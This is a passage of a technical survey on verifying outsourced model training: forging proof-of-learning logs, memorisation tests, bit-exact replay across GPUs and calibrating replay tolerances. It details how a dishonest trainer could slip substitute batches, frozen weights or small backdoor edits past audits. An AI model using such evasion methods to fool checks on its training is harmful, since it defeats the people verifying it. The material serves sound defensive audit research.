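A trainer may also do all the work but lie only about the data, for instance to hide that it used copyrighted text. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed how a trainer might keep the true checkpoints but replace a batch in the log with other examples that have nearly the same gradient. They searched for such batches by drawing many at random and keeping the one whose gradient was closest.

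They also proved that if the real and substitute data come from the same distribution, the chance of finding a match within any tolerance above zero approaches certainty as batches grow. This is because averages over very large batches from the same distribution are nearly identical.

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023). They found conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced a given step, and a verifier can check these conditions efficiently on real checkpoints. Every checkpoint they sampled met the conditions, including some that the earlier method had classed as forgeable.

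The two results are compatible because they define forgery differently. Thudi and colleagues accept a close match, while Baluta and colleagues require an exact one. Baluta and colleagues found that small errors grow during training until the final models differ noticeably, so the difference matters in practice. But a verifier can insist on an exact match only if it can reproduce honest training exactly.

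Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, consider that unrealistic when the original hardware is no longer available. They therefore compared the errors from forged batches with those from honest replays. Their four models classified images, film reviews and census records, and the largest had 5.7 million parameters.

When the forger had to replace a whole batch, its errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error at 32-bit precision. At bfloat16, a faster 16-bit format that rounds more coarsely, they were still about 100 times the largest honest error. A verifier who has measured the honest errors on the right hardware would easily catch these forgeries.

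Replacing a single example is easier, because one example contributes little to the average gradient. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, the error from one forged example was one to ten times the honest error, so some of these forgeries would pass. In other settings, the ratio varied during training from ten to nearly 100,000. Forging worked best when the model already had a low loss on the example, because the example's gradient was then small and similar gradients were easy to find.

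The models in this study were trained on each example many times, so a forger hiding an example would have to replace every appearance, including the early ones, when forging is hardest. Large language models are often trained on a document only once, in a batch with many others. Hiding one document may therefore be easier than in the experiments, but hiding a whole dataset should remain difficult.

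Suliman and colleagues also asked whether an exact forgery could exist. For fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, infinitely many batches may produce the same gradient if the examples can contain any numbers. Finding one with valid pixel values and labels is much harder, and they conjecture that it may be computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) bounds the size of the set of examples whose gradients approximately match a given gradient. Its analysis of batches assumes a smooth loss function, which many networks don't have.

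### Traces of the data in the checkpoints

Language models briefly remember what they have just read, which gives the verifier a way to test the claimed data in every segment without replaying it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the memorisation of an example d by a model with weights W as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

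M is positive if the model predicts d better than comparable text it wasn't trained on. In the paper's experiments, the average M for a segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then declined. A verifier can check whether the data listed in the log follows this pattern. If it doesn't, something in the record is wrong.

Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. Checkpoints interpolated linearly between two real ones showed no fresh memorization of the claimed data, although their losses on unseen text looked normal. Both teams of forgers filled in checkpoints this way. When Choi and colleagues joined two training runs in one log, memorization of the earlier data disappeared abruptly at the join.

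The test can also estimate how much of a segment's data a worker skipped. The verifier sets a threshold for the gain in memorisation so that 10 percent of unseen examples fall below it. It then divides the percentage of the segment's examples below the threshold by 10 percent. The estimate is an upper bound, because a few examples fall below the threshold even when the model trained on them. For example, if 1 percent of trained examples fall below it and the worker skipped half the data, 5.5 percent of the segment's examples fall below it, giving an estimate of 55 percent. In the experiments, the estimate clearly separated segments with 0, 5, 50 and 95 percent of the data missing.

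Choi and colleagues estimate that the test takes 1.3 percent of the compute used for the original training if the verifier samples 1 percent of the data. The verifier can therefore use it to choose suspicious segments for replay with little extra compute. Memorisation was stronger in larger models, but seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low.

The main weakness is undeclared data. If a worker trains on everything in the log plus some poisoned examples, the model still shows all the expected memorization, and the verifier doesn't know what other data to test for. Adding ordinary text equal to 50 percent of a segment's data, or computer code equal to 5 percent, moved the weights far enough to look suspicious. Smaller additions may not, and Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors planted with little data. Liu and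 Sharma cite the low detection rate for added data as a reason to replay steps instead.

Choi and colleagues also propose a defence against altered data. The trainer computes a seed from the hashes of all its examples and a 32-bit number r that it chooses:

s = H(H(d1) ‖ H(d2) ‖ … ‖ H(da) ‖ r)

A public random number generator turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one pixel of an image completely changes both, so the alterations a forger had prepared no longer fit, and the forger can only guess and try again. Choi and colleagues rely on this argument against Zhang and colleagues' attack but did not test it experimentally.

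Some later work avoids replay. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a cryptographic scheme for proving that a model no longer depends on deleted data, adds defences against two published ways of finding substitute batches. *PoLO* (2025) has the trainer embed a hidden mark in the model at each stage, derived from the previous stage's mark. The verifier checks the marks and the model's accuracy, so forgeries aimed at replay do not apply. A worker that embedded the right marks while training on poisoned data could presumably still pass.

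### Which forgeries a hired worker could still use

Suppose an owner hires a worker and fixes the data, their order, the learning rate, the starting weights and the number of steps. After the worker commits to its log, the owner draws segments at random.

| Forgery | Choice the forger needs | Result against these rules |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images | Content of the data | Fails, because the owner replays with its own copy |
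| Start close to the final weights | Starting weights | Fails when the owner compares hashes |
| Shortened log | Number of steps | Fails when the owner counts the steps |
| Near-zero learning rate | Learning rate | Fails, but unmoved weights can pass a fixed tolerance |
| Large genuine updates as decoys | Segments to be replayed | Fails, because the draw ignores size |
| Substitute batches | Data for each step | Works only within the tolerance |

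Fixing the number of steps would stop a worker from saving time by altering images, even if the worker could still alter them. On CIFAR-10, the faster version of the attack took as long as honest training when its log had about 6,000 steps. At that rate, forging a log with all 78,000 steps would take about 13 times as long as honest training.

A fixed tolerance is still unsafe. In the toy example, an honest step from 2.9 leads to 2.92. If the tolerance is 0.05, a worker can stop computing at 2.9, log the same weight from then on, and pass every replay. The same problem occurs in real training because updates usually shrink as the learning rate falls. Zhang and colleagues also found that honest replay errors were larger early in training than later, so a tolerance wide enough for the first steps is too wide for the last. With a relative tolerance, a segment whose weights didn't change fails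 whenever the owner selects it for replay.

SciCheck is the closest experiment to this arrangement, but Nguyen and colleagues let the worker choose the batch order, and none of their simulated cheats exploited this. Thudi and colleagues cite earlier work in which just reordering clean data slowed or stopped learning, or taught a model behaviour that the data did not contain. Every step of such a run would pass a replay, so the owner should choose the order, or at least the seed that determines it.

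With the data order fixed, a worker can still secretly train on something other than the prescribed batch, as long as the result stays within the tolerance of the honest one. Even a relative tolerance of 1 percent may leave considerable room if the worker pushes the weights in the same direction in every segment, because honest updates partly cancel out. In the extreme case where honest updates all point in unrelated directions, 780 updates of equal length move the weights only about √780 ≈ 28 times as far as one. The worker's 780 pushes of 1 percent each add up to 7.8 times the length of one update, more than a quarter of that distance, unless later training undoes them.

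A worker could also replace the weights with an edited version partway through the run. Random sampling would probably miss a single large edit, so the owner should replay the few largest updates as well as a random sample. A small edit in a single segment escapes both checks unless the owner samples that segment. Choi and colleagues note that small changes to the weights could be enough to plant a backdoor.

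An owner can prescribe the training data only if it exists before training. When a model generates its own data during reinforcement learning, the owner would have to replay the data generation as well as the training steps. Otherwise the worker could choose the data, as the forger did in Zhang and colleagues' work.

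## Can a replay match the original run bit for bit?

If a verifier could reproduce honest training exactly, it would not have to tolerate small mismatches, and a worker could not hide deviations among them. Ordinary GPU software doesn't allow exact replay, because two honest machines with the same weights and batch often compute slightly different gradients. By late 2026, several teams had removed these differences, but each method restricts the hardware or number format, or slows training.

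### Why honest machines disagree

Computers do most training arithmetic in *floating-point* formats, which resemble scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The chip rounds any result that needs more digits, so the order of a sum can affect the total. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in FP16, a 16-bit format, with the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1:

- (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
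- 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

The exact value of the second bracket is −65,503, but FP16 numbers of this size are 32 apart, so the chip rounds the result back to −65,504 and the 1 is lost.

Training consists largely of long sums, which a GPU splits among thousands of parallel threads. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that GPU models differ in the number and size of their compute units, so software divides the same sum differently on each, which changes the order of the additions. The order also depends on the *kernel*, the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. Software often times several kernels and keeps the fastest, which may differ between runs. In some kernels, each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order can change between two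 runs even on the same chip.

The way developers divide a run among GPUs also affects whether a replay matches. Each GPU adds up its own share before the GPUs combine their totals, so moving from two GPUs to four changes how the numbers are grouped in the sum.

Different chips can give different results even when they add numbers in the same order. Badash and colleagues computed the dot product of (65,504, 1, −65,504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) on two NVIDIA GPUs. The exact answer is 0.002. The A100 returned 0.0020 and the L40S returned 0, because their *tensor cores*, the circuits that multiply matrices, add and round differently.

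### How a rounding error grows

In the four-worker example, a rounding error would soon vanish, because each honest step shrinks the gap between two copies of the weight by a fifth. In a deep network, the gap may not shrink. If each step widened it by 1 percent, a difference of one part in ten million would grow to the size of the weights after about 1,600 steps. Jia and colleagues' replays of ResNet-20 ended nearly as far from the original as an unrelated model.

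Coarser number formats make the problem worse. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao et al., 2026) ran the model Qwen3-8B on four GPUs instead of two. The change altered 18 times as many predicted tokens in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, as in the 16-bit format BF16. A 4-bit format has so few values that a tiny difference near a rounding boundary can become a jump such as from 4 to 6.

Rounding differences need not harm the model. *MoE Pretraining* (2026), which studies models that use only some of their parts for each input, reports that splitting a run across GPUs differently changes the resulting model but not its quality. A developer who only wants a good model can therefore ignore these differences, but a verifier has to account for them when comparing a replay with the original run.

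### What an exact match is worth

When honest results match bit for bit, the verifier can compare hashes instead of weights. Storing a 256-bit hash for each of 100,000 steps takes 3.2 megabytes, whereas a single checkpoint of a large model can take terabytes. The verifier still needs weights to start a replay, but the worker can keep fewer checkpoints and regenerate the missing ones on request, as in AFTUNE. Protocols that settle disputes by comparing hashes also depend on exact matches.

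An exact check detects even small changes that a worker makes to push the result in a chosen direction. It also catches a worker that computes at lower precision than agreed, almost certainly at the first step the verifier replays.

Honest workers benefit as well. In their tests of ReplayAudit, Xia and colleagues recorded no false alarms in 15,000 checks of clean records.

Exact matching doesn't improve the odds of sampling a false step, however. It also makes every mismatch look alike, because a hash doesn't show how far apart two results are. A worker that installed the wrong version of a library fails the check just as one that skipped the training does, and the verifier needs the weights themselves to tell them apart.

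### Repeating a run on the same equipment

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *determinism*, getting the same result each time on the same machine and software, from *reproducibility*, getting the same bits on different hardware. Determinism is much easier to achieve, but it requires more than fixing the random seeds. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* treats fixing the seeds and making every bit repeatable as separate goals.

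NVIDIA's 2026 article *Scale bitwise-deterministic pretraining with NVIDIA Megatron Core* describes deterministic pretraining in Megatron Core, the company's library for training large models. Rhyner and colleagues, in their comparison of methods, list 2 percent extra running time for training in 8-bit and 4-bit formats. The guarantee of bitwise identical results covers repeated runs of one configuration, but not changes to the batch size, the way the run is split across GPUs, or the hardware.

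At 2 percent, there is little reason not to use it when the verifier has the same equipment. But replaying one step of a run on 10,000 GPUs could then require another 10,000 of the same type, arranged in the same way, though only for a few minutes.

Deterministic training also rules out some fast kernels. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to repeatable experiments with Megatron, tells users to uninstall FlashAttention 3, a fast implementation of attention. Attention kernels often sum gradients in whatever order the threads finish, so they are a common source of differences between runs. The guide also has users fix the method GPUs use to combine their results.

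The Chinese company DeepSeek went further with the training software for its model DeepSeek-V4. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, describe three of the changes:

- DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library, with its own, because cuBLAS picks different kernels for different batch sizes.
- Each compute unit on the GPU writes its part of a gradient to a separate area of memory, and the software then adds these parts in a fixed order.
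- The compiler, which translates the code for the chip, avoids shortcuts that would change a bit.

DeepSeek's software is deterministic end to end, and its result for one example doesn't depend on which other examples are in the batch. DeepSeek reported that its matrix multiplication was at least as fast as a standard method in most major cases. Exact replay is therefore possible at the scale of leading models, at least for a developer who controls the whole system.

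ReplayAudit shows that bit-for-bit replay also works for outsourced fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 training steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched exactly. Their deterministic mode made training steps 9 to 13 percent slower. The models' accuracy at predicting the next token (a word or part of one) stayed within 0.011 percentage points of their accuracy under ordinary training.

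### Logging which way numbers were rounded

Srivastava and colleagues wanted to let the trainer and the verifier use different GPUs. In their method, both compute each operation in 64-bit precision and round the output to 32 bits before the next one. Differences between the GPUs' results begin in the last digits of the 64-bit output, so rounding usually removes them.

Rounding fails to make the two results match when they are on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose both machines round to whole numbers. The trainer gets 2.501 and rounds up to 3, while the verifier gets 2.499 and rounds down to 2. To prevent this, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the verifier rounds the same way.

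But the verifier can't copy the trainer's rounding direction every time. If the trainer gets 3.001 and rounds down to 3, a verifier who gets 2.999 and also rounds down will end with 2. To avoid this, the trainer logs a direction only when its value is far enough from the number it rounds to. Otherwise the verifier rounds to the nearest number. Srivastava and colleagues found that a threshold above a quarter of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers was enough for common operations.

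With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti) produced identical weights when training ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) from scratch and when fine-tuning GPT-2 (117 million).

The rounding log is large, though the threshold and a compact encoding reduce its size. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that proof-of-learning would need more than 140 times as much storage if it compared the weights at every step. That is an unusually demanding version of the method, whose designers expected trainers to save checkpoints much less often.

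The bigger obstacle for large models is speed. Developers train them in 16-bit or smaller formats because GPUs process these much faster, and computing in 64 bits loses that advantage.

A dishonest trainer could also write false rounding directions in the log. The verifier should therefore follow a logged direction only when its own computed value is close to the rounding boundary. The trainer can then influence only roundings that might differ between honest machines.

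### One order on every machine

RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn, removes the need for rounding logs by making every machine perform the same additions in the same order. Arun and colleagues measured an overhead of less than 30 percent on large matrix multiplications. Training and running Llama-3.1-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, took around 60 percent longer with RepOps on an A100. The 2025 version implemented all the operations needed for Llama models and DistilBERT, a small language model, on NVIDIA hardware, but a model with other operations would need further implementations.

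Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, extended RepOps to ordinary processors and Apple chips. They had to settle several details besides the order of sums:

- **Combined operations:** Some chips calculate a × b + c and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. RepOps always rounds twice.
- **Numbers close to zero:** Apple GPUs replace the very smallest floating-point values with zero, so RepOps does the same everywhere.
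- **Random numbers:** The same seed produces different sequences on different chips. RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, however many threads share the work.

They used the library to pretrain Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. They released the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a program for replaying any training step. The program runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips, and the x86 and ARM processors found in ordinary computers.

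To replay a step on one machine, the verifier also needs the examples in the order the cluster used. Most data loaders change the order when the number of GPUs changes. For Open-1B, the team arranged the data into a single numbered sequence of text blocks, then divided the blocks among the GPUs, so each step uses the same blocks regardless of the number of GPUs. The software also combines gradients from different GPUs in a fixed order, which one machine can repeat by working through each GPU's share in turn.

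No volunteer could replay the whole run on one machine, so Donaghy and colleagues invite many people to check individual steps. Exact matching suits this arrangement because nobody has to judge whether a difference is small enough. But if people choose steps at random, about 37 percent of the steps remain unchecked even when there are as many checks as steps, so the organisers would do better to assign steps.

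Rhyner and colleagues put the running time of this approach at 5.2 to 6.8 times that of ordinary BF16 training. The slowdown affects the whole run, including the steps nobody checks. That is hard to justify for commercial training, where a developer could repeat an ordinary run several times for the same money. The approach makes more sense for a small public model that strangers should be able to check on their own computers.

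### Imitating the original chip

Hawkeye makes the verifier imitate the worker's GPU, without changing the worker's software. NVIDIA doesn't fully document how its tensor cores add and round, so Badash and colleagues worked it out by testing them.

One test reveals the order in which the chip adds the terms of a sum. The team chooses a group of terms and gives them huge values that cancel out, while every other term gets a tiny value. Then they run the sum again with the group set to zero. If the two results agree, the chip must have added up the group separately before including any other term, because otherwise some tiny values would have been lost when added to the huge ones. By testing every possible group, the team can reconstruct the full order. Other tests reveal how many digits the chip keeps in intermediate results and when it rounds.

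The resulting program runs on an ordinary processor. It reproduced every matrix multiplication the team tried, including those with 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. The tests covered three generations of NVIDIA GPUs (Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace) and three number formats (FP16, BF16 and FP8). The verifier only needs to know which GPU the worker used.

This adds no overhead for the worker, who can keep using ordinary kernels. The verifier needs much more time, however, because a CPU multiplies matrices far more slowly than a GPU. Hawkeye covers only matrix multiplication, so to replay a full training step, the verifier would also have to match attention, normalisation and the communication between GPUs.

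Yang and colleagues worked out the order in which cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source software library, performs its additions, and wrote open kernels that add in the same order. These matched cuBLAS bit for bit on NVIDIA's H100, GB200 and GB300 GPUs, except in cases affected by a bug they found in cuBLAS. A verifier could use such kernels to repeat a worker's matrix multiplications without relying on closed-source code.

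They also changed a compiler so that it always adds numbers in pairs. For eight numbers, the order is

((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

Adding numbers in a fixed order doesn't have to be slow. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven rounds, but adding them in fixed pairs takes three, because the GPU can add several pairs at once. Of the 27 kernel tests on the H100 and GB300, 19 ran within 10 percent of the speed they reached with a free choice of order, and a few ran faster.

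Another of their tools checks whether two compiled kernels will always produce the same bits. There is one version for NVIDIA code and another for AMD code. When the tool reports that two kernels are equivalent, the result is correct, but it misses some equivalent pairs. Developers can use it to choose the fastest kernel from those that give identical results.

Even this doesn't guarantee a bit-for-bit match. Yang and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's tools may still rearrange additions when they translate the code for the chip, sometimes not until the program loads. A driver update can therefore change the results of a program that nobody has edited, so a training log meant for exact replay should also record the driver version.

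### Making the order irrelevant

CertiSum relies on the fact that the order of a sum affects the result only if the chip rounds along the way. In MXFP4, each block of 32 numbers shares a power-of-two scale, and each number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6 times that scale, with a plus or minus sign. Doubling these multiples gives whole numbers no larger than 12, so the product of two of them is at most 144.

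GPUs usually add up such products in FP32, a 32-bit format that can represent every whole number up to 2^24, or about 16.8 million. If all the blocks have the same scale, a sum of up to about 116,500 products always stays within that range, so the GPU never has to round and gets the same answer whatever order it adds them in.

Blocks with different scales use up this room quickly. If the scales vary by a factor of 16 within each of the two rows of numbers being multiplied, the largest possible product is 256 times as large, and only sums of up to 455 products are certain to fit. Language models need much longer sums. But most values are well below the maximum, and Rhyner and colleagues found that 99.2 percent of results in a training run on web text fitted.

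CertiSum checks this while the model trains:

1. As it converts numbers to MXFP4, it collects a few statistics about each row.
2. It uses them to calculate an upper limit on the size of each sum.
3. If the limit is low enough, it keeps the result of the fast, ordinary multiplication.
4. If not, it calculates the result again with a slower method that is always exact.

The check rarely succeeds for some operations, so CertiSum uses exact kernels for them from the start. These operations include attention and nearly all the multiplications that produce weight gradients, and they account for 46 to 68 percent of the matrix arithmetic in a training step.

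Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200 and obtained identical weights and optimizer state. On the AMD chips, the results also stayed the same when they split the batch, the model's matrices or the text sequences across GPUs in different ways. Agreement between vendors is harder to achieve because AMD and NVIDIA chips round low-precision sums differently even when they add in the same order.

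On models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, CertiSum made each step 15 to 77 percent slower than ordinary MXFP4 training when inputs were smaller, and 12 to 61 percent slower when they were larger. With the larger inputs, it was still faster than ordinary BF16 training, by a factor of up to 1.24. A developer willing to train in 4 bits can therefore get exact replay and train faster than in 16 bits.

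The method depends on 4-bit numbers having few digits. The product of two BF16 numbers can need 16 of the 24 binary digits that FP32 keeps, which leaves only eight for adding thousands of these products without rounding.

### Exact replay in late 2026

The largest tests of each method differ widely in scale:

| Method | Largest test | Where the bits matched | Extra running time for the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
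| Rounding logs | 117 million parameters, fine-tuning | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | Depends on the cost of 64-bit arithmetic |
| RepOps (Open-1B) | 1.61 billion parameters, full pretraining | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 420–580% compared with BF16 |
| Hawkeye | Single matrix multiplications | Three NVIDIA generations and an ordinary processor | None |
| CertiSum | 8 billion parameters, 200 steps | AMD MI350X and NVIDIA GB200 | 12–77% compared with MXFP4 |

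A verifier with the same GPUs, software and layout as the worker can expect an exact match with modest overhead, even for very large models. Across different hardware, exact replay works for small models, short runs in one 4-bit format, or individual operations. None of these methods has reproduced a complete pretraining run of a model with tens of billions of parameters on a different vendor's chips.

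Each method excludes different operations. Megatron users have to give up FlashAttention 3, RepOps needs a new implementation for every operation it lacks, and Hawkeye handles only matrix multiplication. PyTorch, the most widely used training library, has a deterministic mode that stops with an error when it reaches an operation without a deterministic version. The mode's guarantee applies only within a single release on a single platform.

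An exact replay of reinforcement learning usually has to reproduce two programs, because developers generate the training text with one and update the model with another. The two often calculate slightly different probabilities for the same words. To make both reproducible, the vLLM guide combines deterministic text generation with Megatron's deterministic training, but the verifier would again need matching equipment.

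## If results differ slightly, how much difference should a verifier accept?

When a verifier can't expect an exact match, it has to choose a tolerance. It will reject honest workers because of rounding if the tolerance is too tight, and let a dishonest worker change the model and still pass if it is too loose. The choice is easy only if harmful changes are much larger than the differences between honest runs.

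### False rejections add up

An honest worker has to pass every check, so a false rejection rate that looks negligible for one segment can be too high for a whole audit. If the verifier wrongly rejects each honest segment with probability r and replays c segments, the chance of at least one false rejection is

1 − (1 − r)^c

provided that the errors are independent.

| False rejection rate per segment (r) | 25 segments | 100 segments | 500 segments |
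|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 0.5% | 11.8% | 39.4% | 91.8% |
| 1% | 22.2% | 63.4% | 99.3% |

Showing that r is low enough takes a lot of honest training. If 1,000 honest segments all pass, r could still be as high as 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence). At that rate, a verifier would have a 26 percent chance of rejecting an honest worker over 100 segments.

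False rejections also make a failed check less informative. Suppose a verifier replays 25 of 500 segments and r is 0.5 percent. An honest worker fails the audit 11.8 percent of the time, and a worker that tampered with one segment fails 16.2 percent of the time. These rates are so close that a failed audit would be weak grounds for accusing a worker.

Raising the tolerance until every honest segment passes is a poor solution, because a few steps may be far more sensitive to rounding than the rest. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu et al., 2026) studies a system in which a trusted processor recomputes a random tenth of the gradients from an untrusted GPU. Without tampering, the two results usually differed very little, but on rare steps the difference was about ten times as large. A tolerance wide enough for those steps would let a dishonest GPU operator introduce errors of that size on every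 step. The verifier therefore uses a tight limit and, when a language-model gradient exceeds it, recomputes that gradient in 64-bit precision before deciding whether to accept it.

### Measuring honest differences

A verifier could base its tolerance on the largest error that rounding can cause, so that no honest worker ever fails. When a chip adds n numbers one after another, this error is roughly (n − 1) · u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error from rounding once. But rounding errors partly cancel out, so *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), a system for checking the outputs of finished models, also uses a limit of about 4u√n, which holds at least 99.93 percent of the time. For a sum of 4,096 numbers, this limit is 16 times tighter than the worst case.

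Yao and colleagues ran models on four types of GPU and found that the actual differences in language models' results were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case limits.

Tolerances that programmers pick by hand can also be far too loose. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) reports that hand-picked tolerances for testing GPU kernels were typically about 200 times looser than those calculated from correct runs. Tightening them raised the share of bugs detected from 73 to 82 percent, but 1.1 percent of correct runs then failed. That failure rate may be acceptable for a programmer who can look into each alarm, but not for a verifier who penalises workers automatically.

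OVIG, the system by Su and colleagues, calibrates its tolerance for training in a similar way. Before the provider starts, the model's owner or someone it appoints does the following:

1. Train honestly for a few segments, for example five.
2. Replay these segments on several types of GPU.
3. At the end of each replay, compute the gradient on the same batch twice, once with the replayed weights and once with the logged weights.
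4. For every entry in the gradient, record the largest difference on any GPU in any segment.
5. Calculate 23 percentiles of these differences, from the 1st to the 100th, and multiply each by three as a safety margin.

The owner does this for both absolute and relative differences and publishes the results as the *boundary*.

The provider then trains the model and commits to a single chain of checkpoints, which must begin with the owner's model and end with the model the provider returns. Any weights the provider was not supposed to train must be unchanged.

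After a random draw, each member of a committee replays the chosen segments and computes the same two gradients at the end of each. A segment passes only if every percentile of the differences is within the boundary. The committee decides by majority vote.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Proof-of-learning compares the weights themselves. Su and colleagues argue that clipping and scaling can shrink the effect of tampering on the weights, and that equal changes in weights can have very different effects on the loss. For a small difference Δw between two sets of weights, the gradients differ by approximately

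Δg ≈ H · Δw

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose the loss curves sharply in one direction, with a second derivative of 100, and is nearly flat in another, with a second derivative of 0.01. A weight error of 0.001 changes the gradient by 0.1 in the first direction and by 0.00001 in the second. The distance between the weights is the same in both cases.

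This makes the check more sensitive to changes that affect the loss on the chosen batch, but less sensitive to all others. For example, a backdoor might barely affect the gradient on ordinary data. Su and colleagues limit their claims to deviations that are visible in the gradient. The committee already has both sets of weights, so it could also compare them directly with little extra work.

Percentiles show how an error is spread across entries, which a single distance can't. Suppose a gradient has 10,000 entries. If each is off by 0.01, the error vector has length √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. If one entry is off by 1 and the rest are exact, the length is also 1. A verifier who knows that honest errors look like the first case can reject the second because its largest error is 100 times too big.

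The committee can save time by comparing a random sample of entries, drawn after the provider commits. With 200,000 of 24.9 million entries, calculating the percentiles took 0.035 seconds instead of 7.3. A sample works well for errors that affect many entries, but if only 100 entries were wrong, a sample of this size would miss all of them 45 percent of the time.

The choice of measure matters in other systems too. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a design for training on strangers' machines, in which validators rerun part of a worker's training and compare activations by cosine similarity. This measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths, so a result in the right direction but twice the correct size gets a perfect score. Even a threshold of 0.99 would accept an error perpendicular to the correct vector and 14 percent as long.

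### OVIG's test results

Su and colleagues tested OVIG on the language model Qwen3-4B, the text classifier BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. Most tests covered only a small part of each model, such as a single weight matrix in Qwen3-4B.

In a first test without the threefold safety margin, a boundary calibrated on 100 steps wrongly rejected up to 0.433 percent of the next 3,000 honest steps. If each of 25 segments had the same false-rejection rate, an honest provider would fail the audit 10 percent of the time.

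With the safety margin, a boundary calibrated for one setup usually worked for another. It rejected at most one in 1,000 honest segments when Su and colleagues changed which layers they trained or the maximum input length, and none when they changed the verifier's GPU. But a boundary calibrated on mathematics problems rejected 11 of 1,000 honest segments from a dataset of general instructions. At that rate, an audit of 25 segments would fail an honest provider 24 percent of the time. The owner should calibrate on the data it will use.

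These reuse tests had one-step segments. In separate attack tests with segments of up to 4,000 steps, Su and colleagues report no false rejections. For their financial calculations, they assume that an honest provider fails the whole audit 0.5 percent of the time, which they call conservative. With 25 segments, the false rejection rate per segment can then be no more than about 0.02 percent. Confirming that rate would take about 15,000 honest segments without a false rejection.

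In the attack tests, the provider left out a tenth of each batch, reused an outdated gradient, computed in 16 bits instead of 32, or altered the input slightly, for example by changing one token. OVIG rejected every segment with any of these deviations. In one-step segments, the differences averaged between 700 and 2.4 million times the boundary, depending on the model and the attack. For 16-bit computation, they averaged at least 2,000 times the boundary.

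That margin would probably have been smaller if the owner had asked for 16-bit training, as most developers of large models do, because honest errors are larger at lower precision. When Jin and colleagues checked the outputs of finished models in the 16-bit format bfloat16, honest errors were often large enough to hide harmful changes to the activations. Using 32 bits reduced honest errors by three to four orders of magnitude, which left a clear gap between them and the harmful changes. In their training tests, harmful changes to the weights were clearly distinguishable from honest errors even in bfloat16.

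An adversary that knew OVIG's boundary and kept its changes within it failed to alter any of the predictions it targeted, on all three models tested. Su and colleagues tried the same adversary against a version of proof-of-learning that accepts any distance between weights up to the largest honest one. The table shows how many of the targeted predictions changed under that rule:

| Segment length (k) | BERT-large | Qwen3-4B | ResNet-152 |
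|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Under OVIG, the figure was zero at all these lengths. A single distance becomes a weak test for long segments because honest replays drift further apart, so the tolerance has to grow.

On Qwen3-4B, two other checks also did badly. The adversary changed 86 percent of its targets while passing the memorisation test by Choi and colleagues, and 64 percent while passing a test that compares the model's behaviour with that of six honestly trained copies. This comparison of checks covers only the rules for accepting a result, not the complete systems, and it leaves out the relative tolerance that Fang and colleagues proposed for proof-of-learning, which might have done better than a fixed one.

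### Twenty-five segments out of 500

According to Su and colleagues, OVIG adds 14.3 percent to the computation of an unverified run. This figure is for a modelled run of one million steps, divided into 500 segments of 2,000 steps. Five committee members each replay the same 25 segments, or 5 percent of the run.

The zero success rates apply only to segments that the committee replays. Even if the committee never makes a mistake, its chance of catching a provider depends on the draw:

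| Segments with tampering | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 93% |

The verifier will probably catch a provider that cuts corners in a tenth of the segments, but a provider that tampers with only one segment can alter up to 2,000 steps and still escape detection 95 percent of the time.

Having five members replay the same segments protects the owner against dishonest members but doesn't improve these odds. With the same computation, one trusted verifier could replay 125 segments and catch tampering in a single segment 25 percent of the time.

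The 14.3 percent overhead may also be too low for other set-ups. The committee replays 250,000 steps in total, a quarter of the number in the run, so the reported overhead implies that replaying a step takes little more than half as long as training it did. If both took equally long, the overhead would be about 25 percent.

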